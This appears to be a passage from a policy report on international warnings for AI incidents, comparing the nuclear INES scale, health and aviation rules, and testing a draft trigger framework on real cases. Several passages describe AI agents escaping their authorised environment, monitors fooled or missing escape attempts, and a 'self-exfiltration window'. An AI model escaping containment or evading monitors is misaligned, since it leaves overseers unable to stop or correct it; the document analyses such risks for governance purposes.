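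By then the regulator had treated the three reactors as one event and estimated their total release. METI's *INES Rating on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011) gives the estimate as equivalent to 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, more than seven times the boundary for Level 7. A spokesman blamed the month's delay on a lack of reliable monitoring data, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*. But on 22 March, three weeks before the official rating changed, a French institute had published an estimate of 90,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131, which alone was above the boundary. Greenpeace (2011) cited that estimate the same month.

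### Why a high level is not a warning

IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* states that the scale is not for notifying others of emergencies, should not trigger emergency action and does not cover military events. The manual also excludes malicious acts that deliberately expose people to radiation. Countries use the scale voluntarily, and IAEA's *The INES Scale* warns against comparing them by their ratings, partly because they differ in what they tell the public. Urgent warnings under the 1986 convention go through a separate, restricted channel.

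The ruthenium release of 2017 shows why the rating and the warning should stay separate. Under the manual, each terabecquerel of ruthenium-106 counts as six of iodine-131, so the French estimate of the release is equivalent to between 600 and 1,800 terabecquerels of iodine-131. That is Level 5, the same as Three Mile Island. Yet the doses abroad were negligible, and Russia may have had no duty to warn anyone.

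A low rating can be just as misleading. Under the manual, the provisional rating should reflect only what has occurred so far, even if a large release is possible. A reactor hours away from a large release could still be rated Level 3.

INES doesn't forecast how an event will develop, which is a bigger obstacle to using it for warnings than its speed. The INES manual encourages countries to share events at Level 2 or above within 24 hours if possible, and to give a provisional rating when the facts are unclear. After Fukushima, the IAEA also suggested wording such as "at least Level 3". An AI scale should copy this wording but add a forecast. For example, a government could say that an event is at least Level 2 and could reach Level 4 within a day. It should also give the time of the rating, so that the recipient doesn't mistake an old rating for a current one.

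### Is INES consistent?

The nuclear-risk researchers Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette found in 2015 that many events had no INES rating and that the ratings matched the actual damage poorly. They suggested a continuous scale might work better. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, because the scale also covers damage that stayed inside a plant. But a reader who sees only the number can't tell which kind of event it was. Level 5 includes the 1957 Windscale fire in Britain, which released radioactive material, and Three Mile Island, which released very little. It also includes an abandoned medical radiation source that killed four people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia in 1987.

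The scale also stops at 7. Fukushima and Chernobyl share that level, although the Japanese regulator put Fukushima's release at only about a tenth of Chernobyl's. The geophysicist David Smythe proposed an alternative in 2011 that has no upper limit:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the amount released outside the site, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or its equivalent. With the Japanese regulator's figures, Fukushima comes to about 6.9 and Chernobyl to about 8.0, so the formula preserves the difference between them. But it ignores melted fuel that stays inside the building, and officials can't use it until they have an estimate of the release. An AI scale could avoid the ceiling more simply by leaving its top level open and requiring governments to report the underlying figures with the level.

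### What would carry over to AI

The three areas of INES have fairly close equivalents in AI. Harm to people and the environment becomes **harm done**, which would include damage to essential services. Damage to barriers inside a plant becomes **loss of containment**, meaning an AI system or its weights are somewhere they shouldn't be. Defence in depth becomes **failed safeguards**, such as a monitor that missed an escape attempt.

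Containment would be the most useful of the three for warnings. Melted fuel can put a nuclear accident at Level 5 even if nobody is hurt, and an AI agent that nobody can stop should be rated similarly before it does any damage. INES also has a precedent for stolen weights, since the theft of a highly radioactive source is a Level 3 event even if the thief never opens the container.

Counting safety layers would be harder. Nuclear engineers know roughly how much radioactive material a plant holds, so they can estimate how bad the worst accident could be. Nobody can do this with much confidence for a frontier model. AI safeguards are also less independent than they look. If a company uses one copy of a model to watch another, a trick that fools one may also fool the other, so officials should count the two as one layer. The manual's extra level for faults that disable several layers is therefore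 worth keeping.

The nuclear scale's exclusion of military and malicious acts can't carry over to AI, because it would leave out stray drones and nearly all cyberattacks. Drafters would also need a rule on what counts as one event. When a single cause leads to releases from several reactors on a site, IAEA guidance since Fukushima has been to add the releases together. Under the same principle, a company whose model escapes through the same flaw at three data centres could be required to rate the escapes as one event.

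### What would a tenfold step measure?

INES can use tenfold steps because radiation has units. AI has no obvious equivalent, but there are at least four candidates.

**Deaths** are easy to compare across countries, and INES already uses them. One death from radiation makes an event Level 4, more than three raise it to Level 5, and more than about 30 can raise it to Level 6. But most AI incidents so far have killed nobody, and death tolls take time to establish.

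**Money** can measure more kinds of harm, and Stix and colleagues used it for their scale of lost control. But estimates of losses also arrive late, and the same sum matters more in some countries than in others. A $100 million loss is minor for the United States but would be a large share of a year's output in Tonga.

The number of **systems affected** is available sooner, but some computers matter far more than others. Drafters could copy the nuclear scale's iodine conversion and count a hospital server as, for example, 1,000 laptops. However, the factors for computers would be negotiated rather than calculated from the dose each material would cause, as the nuclear factors are, and an attack could spread in ways that make the negotiated factors wrong.

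**Ease of reversal** could be measured by the time needed to undo the damage. Each step would be ten times as long as the one before: 10 hours, 100 hours (about four days), 1,000 hours (about six weeks) and 10,000 hours (about 14 months). Engineers have to estimate repair times anyway, so this figure may be available on the first day. Deaths and leaked model weights would rank above the last step because nobody can reverse them.

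None of these would work alone, but any scale that uses more than one has to set an exchange rate between them. California's definition of a catastrophic risk treats 50 deaths or serious injuries as equivalent to $1 billion of damage, which implies $20 million per casualty. Governments may find it hard to agree openly on such a figure, even if they could accept the thresholds that imply it.

### Ranking an incident by the response it needs

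Several rankings of AI events already exist. The OECD's categories run from hazards to disasters, Stix and colleagues have three degrees of lost control, and the Institute for Security and Technology has six warning levels. Gruetzemacher takes a different approach and ranks an incident by how drastic a response it merits:

- **Class 0:** no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure; the response disrupts a single data centre at most
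- **Class 1:** significant restrictions, such as shutting down groups of data centres or cutting parts of a network
- **Class 2:** widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, at a cost that could affect billions of people

The response also depends on the cause. If an AI system deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating step by step and keeping each measure in place until someone verifies that the threat is gone. If control was lost by accident, for instance because many systems reacted to each other too fast for people to intervene, he prefers automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange.

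INES deliberately avoids ranking events by the response to them, because countries plan for emergencies differently and a cautious government may evacuate a town that turns out to have been safe. Gruetzemacher's classes avoid part of this problem because they depend on the response an incident merits, not the one a government chose. But governments could still disagree about what an incident merits, and he acknowledges that the lines between the classes are unclear.

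The classes are also too coarse for most warnings. OpenAI ended the July 2026 attacks without anyone restricting infrastructure, so the break-in at Hugging Face would be Class 0 at most, and it might not qualify at all under Gruetzemacher's strict definition of lost control. A duty to warn that began at Class 1 would not have covered it. Class 1 could still be a useful backstop, because a government that is considering cutting networks or closing cloud regions should tell the other states that depend on them, whatever else the agreement requires.

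Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", when a highly capable system has just begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify and shut down. The system may have done no harm yet, but it is much easier to stop than it will be later, which is another reason to include a forecast.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below is only an illustration of how the criteria could be combined. No government uses it, and its figures are rough choices. As in INES, failed safeguards and lost containment have lower maximum ratings than actual harm. An event that meets none of the criteria in a column gets a 0 there.

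| Level | Harm done | Loss of containment | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damage below $10 million and no serious injuries | An AI system left its authorised environment, but people stopped it within a day | One failed, but at least two independent ones remained |
| 2 | Serious injuries, or damage of $10 million to $100 million | The system was still active after a day | At most one independent safeguard remained |
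| 3 | 1 to 9 deaths, or $100 million to $1 billion | The system was still active after a day and controlled other people's computers, or someone stole a frontier model's weights | – |
| 4 | 10 to 99 deaths, or $1 billion to $10 billion | The system is active in several countries and nobody knows how to stop it | – |
| 5 | 100 deaths or more, or over $10 billion | – | – |

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how it would work.

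| Event | Harm done | Loss of containment | Failed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 1, or 2 if the clean-up was expensive | 3 at its peak | 2 |
| Espionage campaign that used Claude Code | 1 or 2 | 0 or 3 | 2 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | 0 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

Two careful raters could give the break-in at Hugging Face different levels for containment. By 20 July the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face but were still active on OpenAI's own network. Someone rating the situation on that day might choose Level 2, while someone rating the whole event would choose Level 3. For a warning, the peak level is the better choice until the developer has closed the route the agents used, because the agents may have left something behind on other people's computers.

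Two raters could score the **espionage campaign** three levels apart. The attackers used Claude to break into other organisations' systems for longer than a day, so one rater could choose Level 3. But people directed Claude throughout, so another could decide that nothing had escaped and choose Level 0. This question doesn't arise in INES, which excludes malicious acts. The simplest solution is to limit the containment column to stolen weights and to systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them. Attacks that people direct would then be rated like other cyberattacks, by whether they threaten an essential service.

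In the ricin plot, raters would disagree about the facts rather than the definitions. If the doctor learned nothing useful from ChatGPT, no AI safeguard failed significantly. If ChatGPT corrected his mistakes, its safeguards failed and perhaps only the police prevented an attack. The right provisional rating is therefore "0 to 2", just as "between 3 and 7" was for Fukushima.

Better definitions would not remove all such disagreements. To help reduce them, the INES manual includes more than 50 worked examples, each going through the criteria in turn. Drafters of an AI scale could publish similar examples and ask officials from several countries to rate them separately. If the ratings of an example differed by more than one level, the drafters should rewrite the criterion.

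### At which level might a duty to warn begin?

A government could send an informal alert when an event reaches Level 2 for containment or safeguards, and a formal notification when it reaches Level 3 for containment. A provisional range that includes Level 2 would be enough for an informal alert. On this basis, the ricin plot would call for an informal alert and the break-in at Hugging Face for a formal notification.

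Harm alone should not oblige a state to warn others. A driverless bus crash that killed 20 people would rate Level 4, but other governments would not need a warning about it. The harm rating matters when the same danger could reach another state. A notification scale should therefore not adopt INES's rule that the highest rating sets an event's level. Giving all three ratings adds only a few words to a message and lets the recipient see whether the event is over or the danger is growing.

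Even with three ratings, the scale would miss some events that other states need to know about. When AI developers found weaknesses in widely used encryption in 2026, nothing had escaped and nobody had suffered known harm, so the findings would rate Level 2 at most. An armed drone that crosses a border and turns back within the hour might rate Level 1, although it could start a war. States should therefore use an agreed list of events to decide whether to warn, and use the scale to tell the recipient how urgently to act.

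## Which state must give the warning?

Suppose an American company makes an AI model and sells access to it from servers in Canada. A criminal group in Brazil uses the model to run agents that break into a water company in Kenya and stop its pumps. The developer's logs show that the same agents have been probing water companies in Ghana and Peru. Those two countries need a warning most, because they still have time to act, but it isn't obvious which of the other four governments should give it.

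In this example, the United States is the **developer state**, where a company made the model. Canada is the **host state**, where the model runs. Brazil is the **operator state**, where the people using it are. Kenya is the **affected state**, where the harm occurs.

| State | What it can learn | When | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (affected) | That the pumps have stopped and someone broke in, but probably not who did it or whether AI was involved | Within hours | Further damage at its own water company |
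| United States (developer) | The group's instructions, its account and its other targets | Hours to days, once the company checks its logs | Every agent running on that account |
| Canada (host) | Which machines the attack comes from and who rents them | Usually only after someone asks | Anything running on those machines |
| Brazil (operator) | Who the attackers are | Days to months | The group itself, through arrests |

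Kenya is the first state to find out, but it knows the least. The developer may notice the group before any victim does, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign of 2025, but its government does not automatically learn what the company knows. Chatham House points out that most AI systems run on private infrastructure that authorities cannot see. The times for the United States and Canada therefore depend on the companies reporting at once, which current laws seldom require.

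### How nuclear, health and aviation rules choose

The nuclear accident convention (United Nations Treaty Series) puts the duty to warn on the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility or activity, or over the company that runs it. This normally identifies one state, because a reactor stands in one place and usually has a local operator. In the example, it identifies three states, because the United States has jurisdiction over the developer, Canada over the servers and Brazil over the group. Each could argue that the duty belongs to one of the others. Kenya, the only state that knows anything on the first day, would have no duty to warn.

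The convention does better at reaching the right recipients, because the IAEA must immediately pass the notice on to its members and to any other country at risk. Ghana and Peru would therefore hear of the danger, but no agency yet relays such warnings for AI.

The International Health Regulations put the main duty to report on the country where the event happens. Under an AI version, Kenya would have to report and could do so quickly, but it couldn't say which model was involved or who would be attacked next. A second duty partly fills this gap. A country that gets evidence of a health risk abroad must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours if imported or exported cases, disease carriers or contaminated goods show that the risk could spread. An AI version of this duty would oblige the United States to pass on what the developer's logs showed about attacks abroad. Canada and Brazil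 would have no duty to report until they had evidence of their own.

**Aviation** warnings go in the opposite direction. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the state where an accident occurs must notify the states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured, without waiting for complete information. Kenya would therefore notify the United States and Brazil, and also Canada if drafters treated the host state like the state of registry. Of the three rules, only this one requires the victim state to directly notify the governments able to stop the attack.

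Kenya would have to know whom to contact. An aircraft displays its registration, but an AI agent shows only an internet address, and attackers can use many addresses. Annex 13 has a partial answer. It requires the state of registry or the operator's state to give notice of a serious incident if the state where it occurred is unaware of it.

Annex 13 would not help Ghana and Peru, but Annex 8, another aviation rule, might. It requires the state of design to send essential safety information to countries that have told it they have registered that type of aircraft. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the American regulator issued an emergency directive on 7 November. The directive did not mention the software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, and another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The developer's state usually has the best information,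 but other countries shouldn't have to rely on that state alone.

### What international law already requires

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu strait, with serious loss of life. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5 (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). The court never established who had laid the mines, and the headings of its *Corfu Channel case* (1949) refer only to "persons unknown". It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and warned nobody.

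According to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the court held that Albania should have announced the minefield to shipping in general and warned the approaching warships of the immediate danger. The court derived these duties from basic considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights.

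Canada's position is the closest to Albania's. This principle requires nothing of Canada until its government knows that servers on its territory are attacking Kenya's water supply. After that, the government would find silence hard to justify. The court refused to assume that a state knows about everything on its territory, but it let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by indirect evidence. Albania had watched the strait closely. Few governments watch private data centres that closely, so a victim would find it much harder to prove what the host state knew.

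A state could therefore avoid the duty by not looking for such events. The principle of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent harm to others, makes this harder. It underlies the articles on preventing transboundary harm adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. The care required increases with the danger, and a government must keep up with changes in technology.

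A state's duty regarding private companies is limited to regulating them suitably and enforcing those regulations. After a fire at the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. By the same reasoning, the United States would not be responsible for every mistake an AI company makes, but it could fail in its duty of due diligence if it never required developers to report dangerous incidents.

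In an emergency, Article 17 requires the "State of origin" to notify any state likely to be affected, without delay and by the fastest means it has, and to give it all relevant information available. The International Law Commission explained that "without delay" means as soon as the state of origin learns of the emergency. Notifying does not settle who must pay for the damage, so governments should find it easier to warn others before their lawyers have agreed on who is at fault.

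The state of origin is the one where the activity takes place, or which otherwise has jurisdiction or control over it. If several states have competing claims to jurisdiction, the state where the activity takes place has priority. If states share jurisdiction, each must comply, and they should act jointly where appropriate. Which state this is depends on what counts as the activity. It is Canada if the activity is running the model, Brazil if it is planning the attack, and the United States if it is developing the model.

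### Do these duties cover digital harm?

The 2001 articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). They bind states only where they express customary law, the rules states follow because they believe the law requires it. The duty to warn in an emergency is probably one of their best-supported parts, since treaties on nuclear accidents, rivers and pollution at sea contain similar duties.

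The scope of the articles is a bigger obstacle, because they cover only harm that activities cause "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission added this condition to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy, so a government could argue that the condition was never meant to exclude computers. Stopped pumps are certainly a physical consequence. But the commission also required the harm to follow from the physical nature of the activity and not from a later human decision. In its example, the articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war.

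By this reasoning, the articles fit an AI agent that escapes from a test and damages a water company better than they fit the Brazilian group's deliberate attack. They fit data theft worst, because it may have no physical effect on the victim.

Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that it is, while Britain and Israel have said that states' practice does not yet establish such a rule. The UN's cyber norms include a similar but voluntary commitment. Kenya could make a respectable legal argument that Canada owed it a warning once Canada knew of the attack, but it might lose, so an AI agreement should state the duty explicitly.

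### Developer, host or whoever knows first?

Making the **developer's state** responsible would be simple, since few countries have companies that make frontier models. That state can require the company to hand over its logs, and the company can often end the attack. Bessent's remark about incidents involving a government's own models suggests this option. But the developer's state also has the most reason to be embarrassed, and the rest of the world would depend heavily on Washington and Beijing for warnings.

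The **host's state** can order a data centre to disconnect machines, even if the developer refuses to cooperate. But a large AI service may run in a dozen countries and move work between them in seconds. By the time the host's government understood what had happened, the agents might be running in another country.

A duty on **whoever knows first** would usually produce the fastest warning. It would cover a victim, or an intelligence service with no other connection to the attack. This goes further than the 2001 articles, which only encourage uninvolved states to help. But it gives governments no reason to look for emergencies, and outsiders will rarely be able to prove what a government knew and when.

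The duty could also fall on **all of them**. Suppose each of the four governments has a 50 per cent chance of recognising the emergency and warning others on the first day. If only one has the duty, the chance of a warning is 50 per cent. If all four have it and their chances are independent, the figure is 94 per cent:

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.94

Each government might make less effort if it expected another to give the warning. But even if each government's chance of warning fell to 30 per cent, the chance of at least one warning would be 76 per cent. Sharing the duty would be worse than giving it to one state only if each government's chance fell below about 16 per cent. The real advantage of sharing is smaller than these figures imply, because several governments may depend on the same developer's logs.

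It therefore seems best for the four states to share the duty, with one taking the lead after the first warnings. Any of the four that learned of the emergency would immediately send a short warning. The lead state would then collect the facts, correct mistakes, send updates and announce when the danger was over. The developer's state should lead for as long as its company can observe or stop the system. Otherwise, the host's state should lead. If nobody has identified either state, the affected state should lead temporarily.

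In the example, Kenya would report the break-in within hours. The United States would take the lead once the developer had found the account, and would warn Ghana and Peru. Canada would preserve the evidence on the servers, and Brazil would look for the group. The states' messages would share a reference number so that recipients could tell they concerned the same attack.

Two safeguards would make the duty to warn harder to evade. The lead state should have no power to stop others from sending a warning, or it could use the role to hide a failure by one of its own companies. The agreement should also count a state as knowing about an event once any of its public bodies responsible for receiving incident reports learns of it. Otherwise the US government could say it did not know about an event that had been reported only to California's emergency office.

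### Open models

If the Brazilian group downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer has no logs to check and no account to close. The developer's state has no way to see the attack, so it can't warn others. Brazil is then both the host state and the operator state, so it should lead, though Kenya will probably notice the attack first.

The developer's state can still warn others about the model itself. If the company discovers after release that its model has a dangerous ability, copies may already be in every country, and nobody keeps a register of who has them. A warning equivalent to an aviation safety directive would therefore have to be public, and attackers would read it too. Sending governments a short confidential notice first would give defenders a head start.

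If someone else has modified the model, the original developer may know nothing about the new version. The duty to warn should then pass to the state of whoever published it, if anyone can identify them. If the release is anonymous, the state that discovers the danger has as good a claim to lead as any other.

### States that cannot detect an attack

Many governments have no AI developers to question and few specialists to examine an intrusion. The International Law Commission expects less care from states with fewer resources, but it still expects a minimum of vigilance and monitoring from every state. That is a fair legal rule, but a government can't pass on information it doesn't have. Attackers could also choose to rent servers in a country where nobody is watching. This is another reason not to put the duty on the host's state alone.

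These countries will receive far more warnings than they send, so an agreement should not require them to send equally useful warnings in return. They may also need help with detection. Under Article 8 of the nuclear convention, a member that has no nuclear activities but borders a non-member with a nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study how to set up radiation monitoring. An AI agreement could offer similar help without the border condition, since an agent can attack from anywhere.

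Chatham House suggests that outside organisations use AI systems' public interfaces to monitor how the systems behave, much as financial regulators watch markets before inspecting a firm. This could reveal that a popular model had begun to behave strangely, but it would be unlikely to reveal a single account being used for crime. A small state would still depend on the developer to learn of such an account. Chatham House also proposes that the UN's office for digital technologies develop protocols for AI incidents that cross borders, which it could do without waiting for a treaty.

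### The Kimi case

In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had secretly forwarded requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models. The alleged conduct was deliberate, so the case does not involve a model acting outside anyone's control.

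The relayed requests contained sensitive Chinese data. One user, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about a single person, collected by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company revealed working login details from several major Chinese firms. Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek's relayed requests exposed working logins for a Russian government database.

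Anthropic competes with these companies and is the main source for the claims, which Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports as allegations. But China's internet regulator seems to have taken them seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say the regulator is investigating both companies. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report and that officials had questioned staff at the two under investigation. By 22 September, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

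The rules for choosing a state give odd results here. China was both Moonshot's home state and the state whose secrets leaked, so under the nuclear rule it would mostly have owed the warning to itself. It might also have owed Russia a warning over DeepSeek, but it may not have known of the leak before Anthropic published its report. Under the aviation rule, China would have had to notify the United States, where the company that had received the data already knew about it. The accounts may only have appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and those countries' governments probably knew nothing.

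If the duty fell on whichever state knew first, the United States would have owed China and Russia a warning as soon as Anthropic told it about the exposed logins. Anthropic says that it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities where appropriate, but its account of the Moonshot case doesn't mention telling either the American or the Chinese government. The American government would also have had little wish to warn them, since its intelligence agencies might value a leak of Chinese military data. Existing law probably didn't require a warning, because a Chinese company had sent the data itself and the leak had no obvious physical consequences.

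This was not an international emergency either, because nobody is known to have disrupted an essential service or gained the power to do so. The working logins might have justified an informal alert, since their owners could have changed them within hours. Moonshot should have told its customers, but Anthropic does not know whether it did.

In practice, Anthropic's public report served as the warning. It appeared on 10 September, about six weeks after Anthropic's observations of Moonshot's campaign ended. That was too late to protect the exposed logins, because anyone who obtained them could have used them in the meantime. For leaks of this kind, the company that finds the logins should be free to tell their owners directly, because the owners can change their passwords without either government's agreement.

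## How do draft triggers perform on real incidents?

Few people have tested draft triggers on real AI incidents. The most detailed public attempt seems to be a 2026 study by Gomez and colleagues, six researchers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries, kept eight, and arranged them in a flowchart. They applied it to ten incidents, along with invented variants.

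Each path through the flowchart ends in one of three outcomes. "Escalate" calls for an international response, "alert" for sharing information or offering help, and "discard" for no international action. Escalation does not always require immediate notification, because regulators in several countries may need to work together for months on a problem that is not urgent.

### The eight criteria

An assessor takes the criteria in this order:

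1. **Cause:** Did AI help cause the incident? If not, the assessor discards it, unless the answer is very uncertain.
2. **Scope:** Is the AI system used in an excluded field, such as defence? The framework as written excludes none.
3. **Immediate danger:** Does the incident meet one of three conditions, given below? If so, it escalates without proof of harm.
4. **Pattern:** Does it share a cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor adds their harms together.
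5. **Severity:** Does any recognised kind of harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to democracy, reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")? If so, the incident escalates.
6. **Spread:** Has harm occurred in at least two countries, or is it crossing borders in a way that is irreversible or needs action abroad? If so, the incident escalates. Milder spread across borders leads to an alert.
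7. **Permanence:** Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, the incident escalates.
8. **Near miss:** Did people narrowly avert severe harm, and could the same failure happen elsewhere? If so, the result is an alert. Otherwise the assessor discards the incident.

The three conditions for immediate escalation are:

- AI has given expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
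- someone has taken the weights of a model that would make misuse significantly easier without its safeguards, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained
- the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents

The framework's summary lists theft of model weights without qualification, but the detailed condition would exclude the theft of an outdated chatbot's weights. The condition on control is well worded, because a company that hasn't checked whether it can stop its agents can't claim to be in control of them.

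The criterion on spread is much too broad. It has no minimum level of harm, so an AI-written scam that cost one pensioner in France and another in Spain €500 each would trigger escalation.

The criterion on permanence has a similar problem. Assessors ask whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control, restore the technology and restore society to its earlier state. For each question, they estimate D, the share of the change that nobody can reverse, from 0 to 1. Gomez and colleagues relate this to the overall damage:

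I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost per victim, N is the number of victims, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new normal. If an attack costs each of 200 companies €1 million, 30 per cent of the damage is permanent, and reaching a new normal costs €20 million, I is €80 million.

The formula is only illustrative. In practice, assessors use the highest D that fits the first reports, because a slow response may be impossible to make up for later. This caution is sensible, but the criterion applies if *any* part of the harm is irreversible. Nobody can take back a leaked email, so assessors would escalate even a small leak if it had consequences abroad.

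### What happened to the ten incidents

Five incidents escalated, two led to alerts and three ended in a discard.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude Code, 2025 | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised fake images of real people, including minors, made with xAI's Grok, January 2026 | Escalate | Combined harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
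| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, January 2026 | Alert | Near miss: security researchers found about 1.5 million access tokens, and the company closed the gap within hours |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, from 2025 | Escalate | Combined harm across borders, including deaths |
| AI coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer, February 2026 | Alert | Hazard that could become severe if many agents did the same |
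| Alleged ricin plot in India, 2025 | Discard | No confirmed link to AI |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, 2024 | Discard | Military use |
| School shooting in British Columbia, February 2026 | Discard | AI not in the chain of causes |
| Influence campaign by Russian military intelligence, 2024–2026 | Escalate | Severe combined harm to democracy |
| Russian-linked "Pravda" websites that fed disinformation into chatbots' training data, from December 2024 | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to reverse |

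### Four faults in current laws

Gomez and colleagues use these cases and the EU and Californian laws to identify four ways a trigger can miss serious incidents.

Most current triggers require confirmed harm, which developers often can't see. This is a strong objection to those triggers, but the ten cases hardly test it because none met a condition for immediate escalation. The main example is the school shooting, before which OpenAI had closed the attacker's account without telling the police. But the framework excludes that case, so it would not have produced a warning either.

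Current laws also **treat each incident separately**. Grok produced about 6,700 of the sexualised images an hour at its peak, but each image alone might rate only level 2 or 3. The proposed remedy is to combine incidents that share a cause and occur close together in time. The time limit is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a shared setting or group of users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. This remedy fits the Russian campaign poorly, because investigators connected its parts months or years later, after the time limits had passed, and the parts shared an attacker rather than a technology.

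Some legal terms, such as the EU's breach of fundamental-rights duties, are **too hard to test quickly**. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to choose measurable substitutes in advance and try them on real cases. But a numerical test isn't always usable. The severity scale in their framework has figures for tangible losses but no good measure of distress or humiliation, and it gave harm to children the same score as harm to adults.

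Finally, laws **treat continuing harms as single events**. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a serious potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in 1,000. Such problems have no clear beginning or end, so a trigger based on their existence would make every widely used chatbot a permanent international emergency.

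### Watching for a change in the rate

For continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on abnormal change. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so their supervisors look for losses outside an agreed range. AI developers would have to agree on what to count, measure it continuously, and then set limits for a sudden jump or a sustained rise.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 100,000 users every week, and 0.07 per cent normally show warning signs. It expects 70 cases, and chance typically moves the count by about 8, the square root of 70. An alarm set at three times that variation would sound above 95 cases, a rise of about 36 per cent. With a sample of 10,000, the developer expects seven cases, and the rate would have to more than double to set off the alarm, so a small company could miss a change that a large one would notice.

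A slow increase could also fail to trigger the alarm. If the rate grows by 2 per cent a week, it will almost triple in a year, but the developer may never see anything abnormal if it compares each week only with the last. It should therefore also compare each week with a fixed starting point. It must also keep its detection method constant, or better detection will make the rate appear to rise.

Most such alarms belong in a company's report to its own government. But if the rate jumps after an update that reached users everywhere on the same day, an informal alert could help foreign regulators recognise the cause.

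### Missing definitions and data

Gomez and colleagues argue that triggers fail when the definitions or data they depend on are missing. An official can't act on "severe psychological harm" if nobody has defined it, and even a perfect definition doesn't help if the official can't see the evidence. Three of the four linked Russian incidents left no meaningful sign in any AI developer's systems. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors found the pattern, so even if developers had shared all their data, they could still have missed it.

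Nobody even collects the data needed to judge whether a country needs help in an AI emergency. Under the health regulations, 196 states report every year on 15 capacities, such as surveillance, using 35 indicators. No equivalent exists for AI, so officials would have to judge during the emergency whether a foreign government could cope.

The claim is persuasive for manipulation and psychological harm, but weaker for the most urgent events. A developer can often tell from its own logs that an agent is running where it shouldn't be. When OpenAI's agents escaped in May 2026, the company had the evidence but did not act on it. Better definitions or more data would not necessarily have changed that. In their summary of the study, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend starting with working definitions even if they are imperfect, which is better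 advice than waiting for a complete system.

### How reliable are the results?

Ten incidents are very few, and Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover different kinds of risk, not to represent incidents in general. Two of them overlap, because the training-data poisoning is also part of the Russian influence campaign. Even if the ten were a random sample and every result were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

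Gomez and colleagues also had no independent standard for checking their judgments. They applied their own criteria and published no measure of agreement between assessors, and they acknowledge that others might judge the cases differently. The survey on the health regulations, by contrast, compared officials' answers with those of separate experts.

The paper gives two incidents different severity scores in different places. In one passage, the Grok images reach level 4 or 5 in combination, but in the detailed results they reach only level 3 and escalate because they spread across borders. The psychological harm reaches level 4 in the detailed results but is below level 4 in every category elsewhere. Both incidents escalate either way, but a state whose duty to warn depended on severity alone would not know whether the duty applied.

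The espionage campaign's score is also debatable. It rates as severe because the attackers compromised critical infrastructure in several countries, but they broke into only a few of their targets and are not known to have disrupted any services.

The sample also can't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm. The study mainly tests whether a trigger would miss serious incidents, and it includes no set of ordinary scams or minor failures that the framework should reject. The criterion on spread is so broad that the framework would probably escalate many of these.

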